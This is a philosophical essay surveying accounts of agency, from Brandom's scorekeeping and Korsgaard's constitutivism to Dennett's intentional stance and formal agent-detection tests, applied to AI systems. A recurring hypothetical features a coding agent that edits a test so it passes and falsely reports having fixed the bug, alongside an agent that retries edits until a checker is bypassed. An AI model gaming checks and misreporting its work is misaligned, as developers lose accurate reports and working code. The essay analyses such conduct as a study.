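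The frog is an awkward case for this view, because a frog that snaps at a fly and misses has failed at something whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Brandom can grant that the frog responds skilfully to its surroundings and deny only that it acts for reasons. That seems fair, but it means that his account covers only one kind of agent, and the frog's kind needs a different one.

Scorekeeping doesn't require a human body. Roden cites the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, who thinks that future agents might be robots with strange bodies and even stranger habits, but would still belong to a community whose members justify what they do. Brandom adds that we could map any practice with the right structure onto ours well enough to hold a conversation, a claim he calls "bold and potentially falsifiable". If true, it would give Davidson the link he needed between having a language and making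 sense to humans. But it is hard to see why it must be true, since creatures could hold one another rigorously to inferences about matters that humans can't perceive, or in arguments too long for any human to follow.

### Constitutivism and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher influenced by Kant, derives the norms from the nature of action. *Self-Constitution* (2009) argues that a movement is a person's own doing only if she acts on a principle she can endorse as a law for herself. If she simply does whatever her strongest urge prompts, then on Korsgaard's view the urge produces the movement and she is not its author. Acting on such a principle makes her a unified agent, which is why Korsgaard says that acting is constituting oneself. The principles include taking effective means to one's ends and, following Kant, acting only in ways one could will everyone to act.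 Korsgaard allows that animals act too, with their instincts serving as their principles.

Philosophers call this position constitutivism, because it derives norms from what constitutes agency. Korsgaard compares action to a house. A house is for sheltering people, so one that lets in the rain is bad *as a house*, and nobody needs a further reason to judge it by that standard.

David Enoch's paper "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) grants all this for the sake of argument and asks why anybody should care. A being could say that it is a *shmagent* rather than an agent, meaning that it does much the same things without aiming to constitute itself. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces to make pretty patterns has no reason to aim at checkmate, even if playing chess requires that aim.

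Constitutivists such as Luca Ferrero and David Velleman reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and only agents deliberate. Enoch answered in a later paper that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well.

Enoch and his critics argue about whether the norms have authority, but their exchange also bears on machines. The constitutivist reply works only against a being that asks for reasons, so it would not work against a system that pursued its ends efficiently and never asked why it should count as an agent. A constitutivist can still refuse to call that system an agent. But if shmagents plan, compete for resources and resist interference much as agents do, we learn very little about how to deal with them by refusing to call them agents.

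### Responsibility, human goals and social licences

Other writers connect agency with human practice without requiring the agent to keep score or endorse principles. In the conference talk *Artificial Systems*, Tollon argues that we ascribe agency because we want to know whether someone is responsible for what happened, and that agency is not "out there" in the world for us to discover. He therefore recommends asking how to fit artificial systems into our lives instead of looking for metaphysical criteria they might meet.

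One problem for this view is that a toddler who throws a cup is acting, even though nobody holds her responsible. The view also seems to get the order of explanation wrong. When somebody jiggles the hand of Davidson's coffee drinker and the coffee spills, we excuse him *because* he didn't do anything, so we need to know whether he acted before we can decide whether to blame him. Tollon could reply that an agent is anything it would make sense to hold responsible, whether or not people actually do. But whether it makes sense will depend partly on facts about the person or machine, such as whether it can respond to criticism, and these look much like the criteria he wanted to avoid.

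Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, attributes to machines a minimal kind of agency that depends on people. She adopts three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues: the system is distinct from its surroundings, it does something in them by itself, and it does so according to a goal or norm. Animals have the goals of surviving and reproducing. An AI system may set its own sub-goals, but its overall goal comes from the people who designed it and approved its use. Popa's example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. This is a sensible way to err because the designers want people to seek help, and we can't see that by looking only at how the software works.

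Popa wants to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm through behaviour it learned and nobody is held responsible. She discusses a robot toy that learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. The toy was pursuing its intended goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account, so they are responsible.

On Popa's view, the toy counts as an agent even when it does something its makers didn't want, so the view avoids the objection that a disobedient servant would not be an agent. But the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. People get many of their aims from parents and employers and make them their own. We can also hold designers responsible without making their purposes part of the machine's agency, just as we blame engineers when a bridge collapses without treating the bridge as an agent.

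Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), treat agency as a status that arises when people interact, rather than a property of an individual. This status can vary with the observer and the setting. They think agency makes no sense without accountability, which covers being open to praise and blame as well as having rights and duties. They compared six definitions from AI research of the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. All six gave the agent control over its behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, namely an expectation that agents return favours.

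Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame one, or accept a gift from one and feel obliged to give something back. They expect the questions to sound absurd. They also think institutions could change the answers, and point out that California has both granted and revoked self-driving cars' licence to act within a limited domain.

They also warn against "agency washing", in which a company presents its product as an agent to escape liability. But if being an agent were only a matter of being treated as one, a company that persuaded everybody would have made its product an agent, and there would be nothing left to complain about. The idea of a licence helps, since not just anyone can grant one and there can be good or bad grounds for granting it. Those grounds would presumably include what the system can do, so agency would again depend partly on properties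 of the individual system.

### Can a language model commit itself?

Large language models produce many assertions, so on Brandom's view it matters whether they undertake any commitments. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they don't. He concludes that they can't bear moral responsibility, because responsibility requires an agent that can own its actions as commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet says a language model meets neither condition. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and samples from the results, so any difference between its answers on different runs comes from chance rather than choice. He imagines a model that in one context outputs the claim that people ought to keep their promises, in another outputs a justification for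 breaking them, and has no capacity to reconcile the two.

Keshet relies on John Searle's notion of *intrinsic* intentionality, which a state has by itself, without anyone interpreting it. Brandom's original intentionality depends instead on what the members of a community do to one another, so a model could fail Keshet's test and pass Brandom's.

Keshet is right that random sampling isn't choosing, but a system that samples might still choose, just as people might if their nerve cells had random noise. He also writes that models are not sampled during training, but this is true only of the stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers also train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones.

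The example about promises depends on the two conversations having no shared record. A person who couldn't remember yesterday might contradict herself in the same way. Suppose instead that a coding agent says at the start of a project that it will leave the tests alone. A second program logs the statement and blocks any conflicting change until the agent undoes the change or gives a reason the developer accepts. The log carries over to later sessions, and an agent with a bad record loses permission to edit files.

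How the agent uses the log then makes a difference. If it checks its plans against what it has said, withdraws claims that conflict, and objects when the developer goes back on his word, it is doing what Ruth and Omar did. But if it simply tries one edit after another until something gets past the checker, only the developer is keeping score of commitments, and the log just restricts what the agent can do. Keshet would say that even the first agent merely simulates commitment, since its states mean nothing to it. But that reply assumes that the agent lacks intrinsic intentionality, so how it handles its commitments no longer counts as evidence either way.

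It can also be unclear who has made a commitment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about claiming a bereavement fare. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. So we can track a system's statements and hold someone responsible for them without treating the system as the one who made the commitment.

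### What fixes which norm is in force?

Scorekeeping works only if there is a fact about which norms the players are following. In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) argues that Brandom can't explain what this fact consists in.

Brandom takes the problem from Wittgenstein. If people could follow a rule only by having it explicitly in mind, they would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. So some rules must be implicit in what people do. But any finite stretch of behaviour fits many rules. In an example of Saul Kripke's that Roden retells, someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. All her answers fit addition, but they also fit a function called *quus*:

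*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

When she comes to 57 and 68, addition requires the answer 125 and quus requires 5. Nothing she has done so far shows which rule she was following. Brandom denies that her dispositions to answer can settle the question, because people can be disposed to make mistakes, and if every answer she was disposed to give counted as right, she could never be wrong.

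Brandom proposes that norms exist because people *treat* what others do as correct or incorrect. In the simplest case, prehuman creatures that can't yet talk or think do so by beating each other with sticks. Hattiangadi replies that the beatings fit many different rules. If John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma later punishes him, the punishment doesn't settle whether he violated a commitment to say that the thing isn't blue or a commitment to say that it isn't grue. (Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or otherwise blue.) If Emma has a particular offence in mind, she can already think, and thinking is what Brandom set out to explain. If she doesn't, nothing makes it one offence rather than the other. Roden gives the example of a ticket-taker who opens the door to someone with a ticket. He may be following a rule that admits ticket-holders,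 or one that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles, or he may be misapplying a rule that admits nobody.

One way out is to say that the norm in force is the one an ideal interpreter would find if she knew everything about the group's behaviour. But this explains the ability to interpret by appealing to an interpreter, and Brandom himself complained that other interpretationists leave the interpreter unexplained. Hattiangadi adds that this answer reverses Brandom's order of explanation, in which norms implicit in practice come before explicit talk about norms. Roden concludes that we can't use Brandom's theory to set limits on what future agents could be like, which is part of his case for the unbounded view.

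The best reply is *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019), which builds on work by Joseph Heath. Hattiangadi treats a sanction as a piece of physical behaviour and asks how it could pick out a norm. But some sanctions only change a person's standing. A community might punish an offender by taking away his right to attend the weekly festival, without physically harming him. If a system of norms can consist entirely of these internal sanctions, then it is "norms all the way down" and Brandom doesn't have to derive norms from physical punishment. People inside the practice know what John did wrong because they share the expectations he failed to meet. Salis also argues that attempts to reduce norms to causes themselves rely on notions of possibility and necessity that nobody has managed to reduce.

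This answers the charge that Brandom covertly explains norms by dispositions. It doesn't explain how creatures without thoughts could have acquired their first norm, and Brandom agrees that language users "did not arise by magic". Roden points out that appealing to shared expectations doesn't help, since a creature that expects something already has a state with content. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, thinks that *Making It Explicit* can escape both reductionism and circularity, but only if we correct Brandom's own description of his project.

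This problem isn't unique to Brandom, because anyone who thinks that people mean addition and not quus has to say what makes that so. The objection does more damage to his claim that we could converse with any community of scorekeepers. If only participants can say what their norms are, as Salis holds, a community that we couldn't join might have definite norms even if we saw only noises and blows. Its members would be agents by Brandom's own standard, but we couldn't tell that they were. This supports the evidential reading rather than the constitutive one.

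### What the test-editing agent answers for

Suppose the test-editing agent rewrites the test and then reports that it has fixed the bug. A developer who relies on this report will take the system to be committed to the program giving correct answers. He can see that the report conflicts with the edit without first working out whether the system misunderstood him or wanted something else. This is an advantage over Davidson's approach, where the interpreter could not choose between those explanations from a single edit.

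Whether the system is really committed, or committed only on the developer's score, depends on how it responds when he challenges it. A scorekeeper would either withdraw the report or defend it, perhaps by showing that the old test contradicted the specification. If it withdrew the report, it would also stop relying on conclusions drawn from that report, such as that the program was ready for release. It would also keep score on the developer, and remind him if he had said the day before that the tests were out of date. If the system only apologizes and makes the same edit the next time, it is closer to the parrot.

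The other views lead to different verdicts. Under Popa's conditions, the system would probably be a minimal agent, and its designers would be responsible for the edit. Tollon would ask whether there is any point in holding the system responsible, and Timaite and Castelle would ask whether anyone consistently does. The answer to both questions is mostly no at present, but a change in the law could change that even if the system stayed the same. Korsgaard would ask whether the system can act on a principle by resisting a trained tendency to get tests to pass.

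Of these accounts, Brandom's is the most usable, because a developer can check its verdict. The edit alone doesn't make the system an agent. The system is an agent if it can keep score reliably across many tasks with people who argue back, even though it samples its words and has no body. The chess engine isn't an agent, however well it plays, because it makes no claims that anyone could ask it to defend.

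## The view that an agent is whatever is best predicted as one

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would have disagreed with Brandom about the chess engine. If the best way to predict its moves is to assume that it knows the position and wants to win, on Dennett's view it does want to win, even though it can't make or defend claims. Dennett is an interpretationist like Davidson, but he doesn't require a system to speak, to have the right history or to resemble a person.

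### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance also works for hearts and kidneys. It fails if the thing breaks, or if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical stance.

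The third strategy is the *intentional stance*:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett adds rules for filling in the steps. We start by assuming that the thing believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is still right that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. With people, we start from basic desires such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add desires for whatever they believe to be a means to these.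 We also assume perfect rationality at first and lower our estimate when we have to. This method is much like Davidson's principle of charity, but used for prediction.

The method is efficient. Dennett imagines overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. Anyone who hears this can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. To make the same prediction from physics alone, you would have to calculate many other things, such as how hard the car would brake at an intersection five miles away.

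Dennett thinks the stance works on most mammals, and that people can use it to design better traps for them. He thinks it also works on birds, fish, insects and clams, and even a little on lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path. Dennett considers it hopeless to sort such cases into things that really have beliefs and things we merely treat as if they had them. He holds instead that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

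### Real patterns

This view can make agency seem to depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict the stock market particle by particle, without needing to mention beliefs. Are we then not believers from their point of view?

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his finger and vocal cords will move. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have responded the same way. The Martians could calculate each variation separately, but they wouldn't see what the variations have in common. Dennett also points out that Martians who theorize and communicate must treat themselves as having beliefs,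 so they can't lack the concept of belief.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a picture of 900 dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each of its ten rows alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except where a random process has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. If nine dots are wrong, it takes about ten bits to say where each one is, so the whole message needs well under 200 bits. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that this method no longer saves any bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it piece by piece, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Manolo Martínez and a colleague later derived a related criterion from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest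 program that produces the data.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It uses a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict everything that happens. Yet some arrangements of cells glide across the grid, and people have shown how to build a working computer from them. The computer would take up about ten trillion cells and could play chess against itself.

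Nothing in this world is hidden, and no cell has beliefs. Someone who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations to find out what happened next. Someone who knew that the cells were playing chess could work out White's best move and translate it back into cells. She would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the computer. But she would avoid most of the calculation, which would be possible only if there were some order among the cells for her to exploit.

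Dennett's view is a version of the constitutive reading, because he takes being predictable in this way to be all there is to having beliefs and desires. But it doesn't make agency depend on humans. The norms involved are standards of reason, and Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we can't. He does think that a pattern must be recognizable in principle, and that two different interpretations of one person may pick out equally real patterns, but neither claim requires the interpreter to be human.

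### A sign of agency, or agency itself?

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), the philosopher Christian List says that many people will find it too interpretivist to hold that a system is an agent *because* someone can usefully interpret it as one. He instead defines an agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be or rank the possibilities. But he keeps Dennett's method, and holds that if we need the intentional stance to explain what a system does, that is good evidence that it has this capacity.

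List compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. He also compares it to gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but nobody thinks gravity consists in the success of their explanations.

Dennett holds that being successfully interpretable as an agent is what makes a system an agent, while List treats it as evidence that the system is one. If List is right, there could be agents that nobody can usefully interpret, and systems that we interpret very successfully but that aren't agents. Dennett's definition rules out both, at least if "nobody" covers every possible interpreter.

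A licence is only useful as an indicator because we can also put people in a car and watch them drive. List needs some comparable way of checking for agency that doesn't just repeat the original evidence. The best candidate is his account of control, on which a mental state controls an action if the action would not have happened without that state, and would still have happened in similar circumstances with it. We can test this by changing the state and seeing what follows. (List also cites evidence that language models form internal representations of places and dates.)

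Dennett could accept much of this. He insists that finding a predictive pattern of this kind *is* finding a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. So Dennett and List agree about nearly every ordinary case. They disagree about systems that behave exactly as an agent would but produce the behaviour in some peculiar way.

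### Lecterns and thermostats

A more familiar complaint is that Dennett's test is too easy to pass. He raises it himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that we learn nothing new from the prediction, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit. With people and animals, the intentional stance gives us predictions we couldn't practically get any other way.

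The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because people do understand it as keeping the room at a certain temperature. Dennett is willing to grant it half a dozen beliefs, though he doubts that they are about heat. Connected to a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye to see when people are shivering, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to think of another job the device could do without internal changes. At some point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about that particular room.

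That explains how a thermostat differs from a person, but only as a matter of degree, and it leaves the ordinary thermostat with a few rudimentary beliefs. Dennett also appeals to what is practical, so whether something counts as an agent depends on who is predicting it. An engineer can predict a thermostat without taking the intentional stance, and Nozick's Martians could predict us the same way.

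A better answer is the "unity condition" that *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies to the thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. When we say that the animal wants food, we group together cases that would otherwise have nothing in common. With a thermostat, one simple mechanism covers every occasion on which it "wants" the room to be warmer, so the desire doesn't unify anything. Whether a mechanism covers the same cases as a desire doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. The condition excludes the thermostat, and it probably keeps the clam only if the clam has more than one way of protecting itself.

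### The machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would do as well in Turing's test as an intelligent person, and we could predict its behavior just as well from the intentional stance. But Block concluded that the intelligence it displays belongs entirely to its programmers, because it only retrieves lines they wrote.

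No one could build this machine. If the interrogator could choose among just 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, after 27 turns there would be 10<sup>81</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe by the usual estimates. Dennett can therefore say that anything small enough to exist must produce its answers in a more efficient way. In *True Believers*, he argues that his criterion, though it looks shallow, severely constrains what a believer must be like inside.

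This reply helps if we want to know what to conclude about an actual machine that talks sensibly, but it doesn't rescue the definition. If having beliefs just is being predictable from the intentional stance, then a machine with a table would have beliefs even if the table were impossibly large. List can say more simply that the table isn't an agent, but that good predictions are still strong evidence of agency in the systems we do meet, because we will never meet such a table.

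Some interpretationists respond to cases like this by adding conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions also obtain. They treat Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance must explain a system *better* than the other two stances as such a condition, because it excludes thermometers.

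That supplement doesn't exclude Block's machine, because its table is far too big for anyone to use in making predictions. To exclude it, we need a condition on how the behaviour comes about, for example that the system works out new answers from information it can use for many purposes. The condition shouldn't mention brains, because an agent would then have to resemble humans on the inside, and we would lose the main attraction of Dennett's approach. Even a condition that doesn't mention brains has a drawback, because behaviour alone can no longer show that something is an agent.

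### The AI stance

Strasser and Wilby object that taking the intentional stance toward present machines attributes too much to them. A person who can reason about chess can also reason about lunch, but an artificial system, they argue, follows rational patterns only within the domain it was designed for, and the intentional stance does not apply outside that domain. Yet taking the design stance attributes too little to the system, because it does choose its means intelligently within its domain.

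They propose an "AI stance" between the two, in which we treat the machine as fully rational about means but not rational about ends. It may be much better than we are at finding a way to reach a goal, but it can't compare, evaluate or reconsider goals, since a designer or user supplies them. They quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacked "diverse and shifting and self-generated ends". Dennett added that if Watson ever fully joined the human practice of giving and evaluating reasons, it would stop being a tool and become a colleague, a view surprisingly close to Brandom's.

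The part of this argument about narrow domains is out of date. As List notes, current systems cover a great many subjects and tasks, so it is no longer true that attributing goals to them helps predict their behavior only within a small area.

The part about ends may not mark a sharp difference from people. Dennett observes that we don't expect anyone to have a further reason for wanting comfort or survival. Humans didn't choose these ends either. But we do weigh them against each other and sometimes give one up, so the useful question is how far a machine can do the same when its instructions conflict. An AI stance that assumes the answer would keep us from finding out. The stance is still a good starting point for predicting a system whose user has given it one clear goal.

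### Agents and devices

Dennett leaves it vague how well the intentional stance must do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace his verdict with a probability. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A *device* hypothesis states directly which output follows which input. An *agent* hypothesis states a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. Bayes' rule then gives

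odds of agent to device after watching = odds before watching × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device).

Suppose something is moving around on a grid, and we start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against its being an agent. We watch it make ten moves. Under the agent hypothesis, it is trying to reach a red balloon, and each move had a probability of 0.9 beforehand. Under the device hypothesis, each move had a probability of 0.25, which is no better than guessing among four directions. Each move multiplies the odds of agency by 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, so ten moves multiply them by 3.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 366,000. Dividing by 1,000 gives odds of about 366 to 1 in favour of agency.

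Ten moves overturned a strong prejudice against agency only because the rival hypothesis predicted them so poorly. Suppose someone thinks of a better device hypothesis, such as "go straight until you reach a wall, then turn right", which gives each move a probability of 0.8. Ten moves then multiply the odds of agency by only (0.9 ÷ 0.8)<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.2, so the odds are still about 308 to 1 against. The evidence that something is an agent is therefore never better than our search for a simple mechanism that would behave the same way.

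Orseau and colleagues tried out their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses let its next move depend on its last move and on what is in front of it. The agent hypotheses say that it wants one of the balloons but makes occasional mistakes. They started with even odds and got these results:

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device came to more than 200 million to one.
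- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by roughly 900 to 1.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds favoured an agent even more strongly. The balloon was hard to reach, so getting there by any route was good evidence of a goal.
- When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither hypothesis did well, and the probability that it was a device came to 0.92.

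In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course towards another. The device hypotheses predicted this better than agent hypotheses that allowed only a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally switch goals, the agent hypotheses predicted it much better. The triangle's path was the same in both comparisons, and only the observer's assumptions about agents had changed.

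The method also explains why the thermostat seems like a borderline case. The mechanical description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting". The difference is much larger for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that is a network picking moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

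This view runs into difficulty if we count every possible computer program as a device, because some programs contain a goal and a planner and behave just as the agent does. Describing an agent as a device then takes only the few extra bits needed to describe the planner. However long we watch, the advantage of the agent hypothesis can never exceed that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the time a program takes to run as well as its length. That makes sense, but the verdict then depends partly on what we treat as hard to compute.

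### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent only if its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, would change if its actions had different effects. They think watching what a system actually does isn't enough. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so a test that looks only at behaviour might credit the rock with the aim of stopping it. But the rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

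They illustrate this with a mouse that stands in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

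and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. So it should go right. Now we move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to find out. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right *because* that led to cheese. We could also leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from where it was heading. A mouse that wants cheese should then learn to set off in the wrong direction.

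The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues make this precise by imagining many trials. A change can last through all of them, which gives the mouse time to learn, or it can happen in a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy. Only the first kind shows whether the mouse has a goal. By making many such changes and recording which ones each policy responds to, they can work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions aim at. They prove that this procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions.

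The thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it won't adapt, and they count the whole training process as the agent.

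This result may not apply to some recent systems. A language model's internal settings don't change while it works, but it reads error messages and instructions, which can change what it does next. If it adapts within a single session to information about the effects of its actions, it passes the test without its creators' help. The definition allows for this, since Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy *in general* won't be an agent.

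The difference from Orseau and colleagues is smaller than it looks. An observer who saw the rock in pipes of many sizes would soon drop the hypothesis that it wanted to stop the water. We should therefore choose to observe situations in which having a goal and having a habit would lead to different behaviour.

### Reading beliefs off a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also begin from Dennett, but they suppose that we already know exactly how a machine works, so we don't need the intentional stance to predict what it does. They ask instead whether we can *consistently* interpret the machine's physical states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices.

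A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a problem in which someone has to act without seeing everything that matters. For example, suppose a machine has a counter that goes up by one when it detects a click on its left and down by one when it detects a click on its right. We propose that the machine is looking for cheese, which is initially equally likely to be on either side, and that each click comes from the side with the cheese with probability 0.8. We interpret a count of *n* as the belief that the odds are 4<sup>*n*</sup> to 1 that the cheese is on the left. After one more click on the left, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The counter now reads *n* + 1, which we interpret as odds of 4<sup>*n*+1</sup> to 1, so the interpretation is consistent. If the machine also goes left whenever the count is positive and right whenever it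 is negative, it does the best it can to get the cheese.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of this kind. The interpretation has to be consistent, but the beliefs it attributes to the machine don't have to be true, so there may be no cheese anywhere. They can therefore describe an agent that is completely wrong about its surroundings, which is harder if we judge it only by its success.

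The definition is very strict in one way. If the counter stops at 3, a further click on the left leaves it unchanged, and the interpretation fails. Real creatures forget things and make poor choices, so no human being would qualify. Biehl and Virgo offer one exact example of what it could mean to be an agent, without claiming that their assumptions are realistic, and they expect other assumptions to lead to other kinds of agent.

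In another way, the definition is very broad. If we interpret a machine as facing a problem in which every outcome is equally good, whatever it does is optimal. As with the lectern, consistency alone can't exclude this interpretation. The interpretation must also let us say something about the machine that we couldn't have said as briefly without it, which was Dennett's original requirement.

### Relative to a frame, or relative to us?

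Each of these formal tests requires someone to make a choice before applying it. Orseau and colleagues need a list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. Kenton and colleagues have to decide whether to include the process that created the system. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine plus an interpretation, so someone has to choose the interpretation.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can measure it only relative to a reference frame. Their argument is that each property Barandiaran and others consider essential to agency depends on a frame. The thermostat can illustrate this kind of argument. Whether it is separate from its surroundings depends on whether we draw the boundary around the switch, the whole heating system or the house. Whether it is the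 source of the warmth or merely passes on what its owner did depends on how far back we trace the causes. Whether it has a goal depends on which descriptions we allow as goals, since "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "obey the laws of physics" both fit everything it does.

Agency can depend on a frame of reference without depending on an observer, although the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, whether or not anyone is watching. Likewise, once we have specified a boundary, a set of possible goals and a list of rival hypotheses, it is a matter of fact how well the agent hypothesis does. Any observer need not be human either, since Orseau and colleagues wrote their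 method for a mechanical one.

Human habits influence which frames we use. We draw boundaries around things we can buy, switch off or sue, and we think of goals that we might have ourselves. A system might steer very effectively towards something that is hard to express in any human vocabulary. In the frames we normally use, it would look like a complicated device or like noise. On this view, the system could still be an agent relative to some other frame.

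Physics has exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and it identifies some quantities that are the same in every frame. Nobody has comparable rules for agency, which limits the comparison with motion. Until somebody does, we need another way to exclude silly frames, or even the lectern will be an agent relative to one of them. The best way we have is to ask how much a frame lets anyone predict for the effort it takes.

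### The test-editing agent

By Dennett's standard, the test-editing agent is very probably an agent. The design stance mispredicts its behavior, because its developers meant it to repair faulty programs and it changed the test instead. The physical stance is unworkable for a system with billions of internal settings. "It wants the test to pass" is short and predicts the edit. If the same phrase also predicts what the system does with unfamiliar programs, in several programming languages and after its first attempts fail, the system meets the unity condition too. The AI stance leads to the same conclusion, with the qualification that the system took its goal as given and showed intelligence only in choosing the means.

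However, the edit alone is weak evidence, because a simple habit of rewriting test files whenever a test fails would also have produced it. Even a hundred such edits would hardly change the odds between the two hypotheses. The developer needs cases where the hypotheses predict different behavior. Locking the test file provides one, because a system with only the habit will keep trying to edit it. If the system changes its behavior in the same session, it passes Kenton and colleagues' test on its own, but if it does so only after its makers retrain it, the agent is the system and its training together.

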